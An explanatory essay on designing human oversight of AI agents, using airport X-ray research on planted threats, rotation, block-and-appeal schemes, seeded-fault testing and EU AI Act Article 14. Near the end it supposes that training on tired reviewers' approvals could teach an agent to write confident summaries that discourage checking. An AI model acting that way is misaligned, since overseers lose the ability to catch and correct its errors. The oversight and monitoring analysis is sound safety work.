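Airports already plant faults by projecting stored images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags, a method called *threat image projection*. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the planted image, and if not, the bag goes for a search. The system also reveals the planted images that screeners miss. Airports use the results to measure performance, and they hope that seeing threats more often and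 getting regular feedback will keep screeners alert.

The method measures detection performance fairly well. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had judged over four years, and compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. However, screeners overall caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted ones. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through.

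The system could not distinguish false alarms from bags that screeners rejected for other reasons, such as a large bottle of water. Buser and colleagues therefore had hit rates but no false alarm rates, and could not calculate d' or the criterion.

The gap between planted and real threats may exist partly because some planted images look wrong, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt are neatly aligned. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 screeners 600 planted images, with and without the threats. About one planted image in six had a misaligned threat, which screeners found more easily. The effect on the overall score was small. Without the misaligned threats, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would rise from 11.7% to an estimated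 12.8%.

Whether planted images help screeners find *real* threats is less certain. Riz à Porta and colleagues state that they do, but cite earlier publications rather than testing it. The best support among these airport studies is indirect and comes from the 71 screeners described above, who caught more threats when threats were common but also raised more false alarms. Planting threats should therefore make people more willing to report a threat, but not necessarily better at recognising one.

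That could still help a lot where faults are rare. In the worked case, only ten of the 9,415 unflagged actions are harmful. A reviewer with a d' of 2 who tried to make as few mistakes as possible would catch fewer than 1% of the harmful actions. If planted faults raised the total share to 2.9%, the rate at Buser and colleagues' airport, the same reviewer would catch about 22% of the real ones and wrongly stop about 28 harmless actions. But this would take about 270 planted faults, and the reviewer would have to look at every unflagged action. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer adjusts to the new base rate as an ideal observer would, and people usually adjust less.

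For AI assistants, planted faults have so far been used mainly for measurement, as when Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues propose that missing a planted fault should also lead to a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working to raise their scores.

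Missing a single planted image is also poor grounds for retraining a screener. Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions with consequences for an individual require a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images per screener. The number needed rose over the four years because most screeners' scores had moved close to the maximum, where differences between them are hard to see.

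Reviewers can also learn bad habits from planted faults. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that nothing was planted. Similarly, a code reviewer might learn to look for the kinds of defect the company's testing team tends to plant. Using faults from real incidents and regularly replacing faults that everybody finds would reduce this risk.

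### Rotation and breaks

European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at the X-ray display before a break or a different task. In the experiment with 71 screeners, one group followed this pattern, with ten-minute breaks, and the other worked the full hour without a break. Breaks made no detectable difference to the hit rate, the false alarm rate or sensitivity. Neither group's performance declined over the hour, so there was no decline for the breaks to reverse. However, screeners without breaks reported more distress.

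An hour-long laboratory session is an easy test, especially when at least one image in eight contains a threat. In the more realistic field study, screeners could stop whenever they felt tired. They stopped after about 35 minutes on average, and most of those who answered a survey thought about half an hour was ideal. Together with the drop in the hit rate under heavy load, this suggests that breaks matter most for busy reviewers and may do little for someone who handles a few prompts an hour.

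Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation for people who oversee AI agents. They also want reviewers to do the underlying work regularly without AI, to preserve their skill rather than their attention. A programmer who no longer writes code may eventually be unable to recognise bad code, however well rested they are. A company would have to follow its reviewers for months or years to find that kind of loss, because an hour-long experiment cannot reveal it.

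### Blocking first and reviewing appeals

With automatic blocking, the monitor stops every flagged action and a person reviews only those that someone appeals. This changes the outcome for actions that nobody reviews. If users appealed every block, the reviewer in the worked case would face the same 585 decisions and presumably make the same mistakes.

Suppose instead that users appeal the blocks on 200 of the 495 harmless actions and 20 of the 90 harmful ones, and that the reviewer judges them as accurately as before. The reviewer releases 180 harmless actions and four harmful ones. The system then stops 86 harmful actions instead of 73, and the reviewer makes 220 decisions instead of 585, but 315 harmless actions remain blocked.

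These results depend on which blocks users appeal. If users appeal all 90 harmful blocks because they don't recognise the danger, or because an attacker has persuaded them that the action is necessary, the reviewer releases 18 of them and most of the benefit is lost. Anthropic's comparison of its classifier with paid testers is direct evidence for the blocking, but it did not measure how well users judge requests returned to them after a block, the step that depends on human attention.

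The harm from the remaining blocks also varies. A false alarm may delay a coding agent by only a few seconds, but wrongly blocking a payment or medical order could do real damage before anyone reviews the appeal.

### How to test an oversight arrangement

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. Serious harm is usually too rare to measure directly, so a test has to use seeded faults. The test also needs correct items, including some that look odd, to measure false alarms.

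Reviewers should do some of the work without the monitor to provide a baseline. If they catch 40% of the faults the monitor misses when they work alone, but only 10% when it is running, the monitor's silence has made them check less. Researchers can see this only by comparing the results with the unaided baseline. They should also calculate how well the monitor would do alone if it blocked everything it flagged. If human review does worse than that, it needs another justification, such as fewer needless stops.

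Evaluators should report results for flagged and unflagged faults separately. In the worked case, the reviewer catches 80% of the flagged harmful actions and 10% of the unflagged ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give an average of 45%, but in use the reviewer catches 73%, because the monitor flags nine in ten harmful actions.

Sensitivity and the criterion also need separate figures, because they call for different remedies. Small tests often produce a hit rate of 100% or a false alarm rate of zero, which would make d' infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction:

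corrected hit rate = (hits + 0.5) / (faults + 1)

The same correction applies to false alarms. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 faults and rejects two of 20 correct items has a corrected hit rate of 78.6% and a corrected false alarm rate of 11.9%. These rates give a d' of about 1.97 and a c of +0.19.

Reviewers should work under their usual conditions, with the normal number of prompts, their other duties and sessions of normal length. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, so a short test would have overestimated how many they catch. Faults should appear at random times throughout the session and be as rare as is practical.

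When faults are rare, however, it takes a long test to measure the detection rate precisely. If 16 of 20 faults are caught, the observed rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 92% (calculated by Wilson's method, which works well with small samples). The interval narrows slowly as the test grows.

| Faults caught | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
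| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

Comparing two arrangements takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% in the share of faults caught, a team needs about 200 faults in each condition. If one action in a hundred is a seeded fault, each condition needs about 20,000 actions. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of faults, the reviewer would have to catch 59 in a row.

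A team can reach such numbers by pooling results from many reviewers, which is enough to judge the arrangement but not any one person. The faults must also vary. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved some silent defects far more often than others. Showing the same five faults to 40 people produces 200 results, but the team would learn little from them about a sixth fault. The interval in the table is calculated for independent results, so it would be too narrow for such a test.

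### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. It would apply to a system that ranks job applicants but probably not to an ordinary coding assistant.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output, which paragraph 4(b) calls automation bias.

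The article also sets a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for police, border and asylum work, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the yes/yes rule from the discussion of joint decisions. If each person confirmed 80% of true matches and 10% of false ones, and their errors were independent, the pair would confirm 64% of the true matches and 1% of the false ones. The rule makes sense if the main danger is acting against the wrong person.

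None of this applies yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, the National Law Review reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in the areas listed above. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the requirements partly because the technical standards were late, and most are still in development.

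Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that measures against automation bias may lead people to reject AI output too often. Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, although people may also distrust an algorithm without good reason. A provider that wants to avoid penalties therefore has an incentive to encourage suspicion, for instance by having the system display warnings that its output may be wrong. The additional mistakes would harm the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about, rather than the provider. For example, an overcautious official might overturn a correct assessment of an applicant.

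Laux and Ruschemeier present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed it. In the worked case, a warning that made the reviewer more suspicious, but no better at recognising harm, might raise the hit rate on flagged actions from 80% to 90% and, with the same d', double the false alarm rate from 10% to 20%. The reviewer would stop nine more harmful actions and about 50 more harmless ones. This would be an improvement if a harmful action is more than 5.5 times as bad as a needless stop, and overcorrection if it is less. The experiments on warnings and training described earlier mostly measured how often people followed wrong advice, so they provide little evidence on whether people also started to reject correct advice.

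A second objection is that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls workload, staffing and rotation. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to the extent that they control the causes of the bias. They also fear that providers will try to meet the awareness requirement by adding a notice to the manual, and they think the law should require measures that reduce the bias.

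Proving a violation would be difficult in either case. A single bad decision can't show that an official was biased, because even a careful official sometimes follows wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check recorded decision times for signs of inattention. A test with seeded faults would provide much stronger evidence, if the organisation had run one before the dispute began.

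### Should a person still approve actions when a machine detects more?

Anthropic's results are strong evidence against relying on routine approval. Its classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the paid testers did, and adding the testers' judgment would have caught hardly any more. Approval can also do harm by making a system look safer than it is. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, thinks too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once someone is looking.

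Defenders of human approval reply that a classifier that scores well on known dangers may still miss unfamiliar ones. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might fail, because agents are built to handle tasks their designers didn't foresee. A user may also know things that aren't in any log, such as that a folder with an ordinary name holds the only copy of a thesis. Some decisions, like dismissing an employee, arguably need a person who can be held accountable for them, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

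Mitchell and colleagues also consider the reply that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that this depends on future progress and that training on users' approval could make matters worse. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work, they may train the agent to write confident summaries that discourage checking. This mechanism is plausible, but it is not an observed result. It is a reason both to keep reviewers alert and to avoid collecting thousands of careless approvals.

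The effect of human approval depends largely on whether the reviewer can release actions the monitor has flagged or can only block additional ones. In the worked case, the reviewer released 18 harmful actions that the monitor had flagged. If the monitor had blocked every action it flagged and the reviewer could only block more, the total stopped would have risen from 90 to 91. Adding a reviewer who can only block more actions cannot let more harmful ones through, unless designers weaken the monitor because they expect people to catch what it misses.

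However, it can waste a lot of time. To catch that one extra harmful action, the reviewer had to watch 9,415 actions that the monitor had passed, which would take 78 hours at 30 seconds each. Few organisations would pay for that, and a reviewer who found one harmful action in two weeks of work would probably not stay attentive.

The evidence therefore favours automatic blocking for routine actions, with human approval for the few that could do serious or irreversible damage. Anthropic gives similar advice about high-stakes changes. If 200 of the unflagged actions were payments, deletions or public announcements, a person could check them all in under two hours, or spend several minutes on each over a couple of days. The team should select these actions by how much damage they could do rather than by the monitor's score, since the monitor has already classified them as safe.
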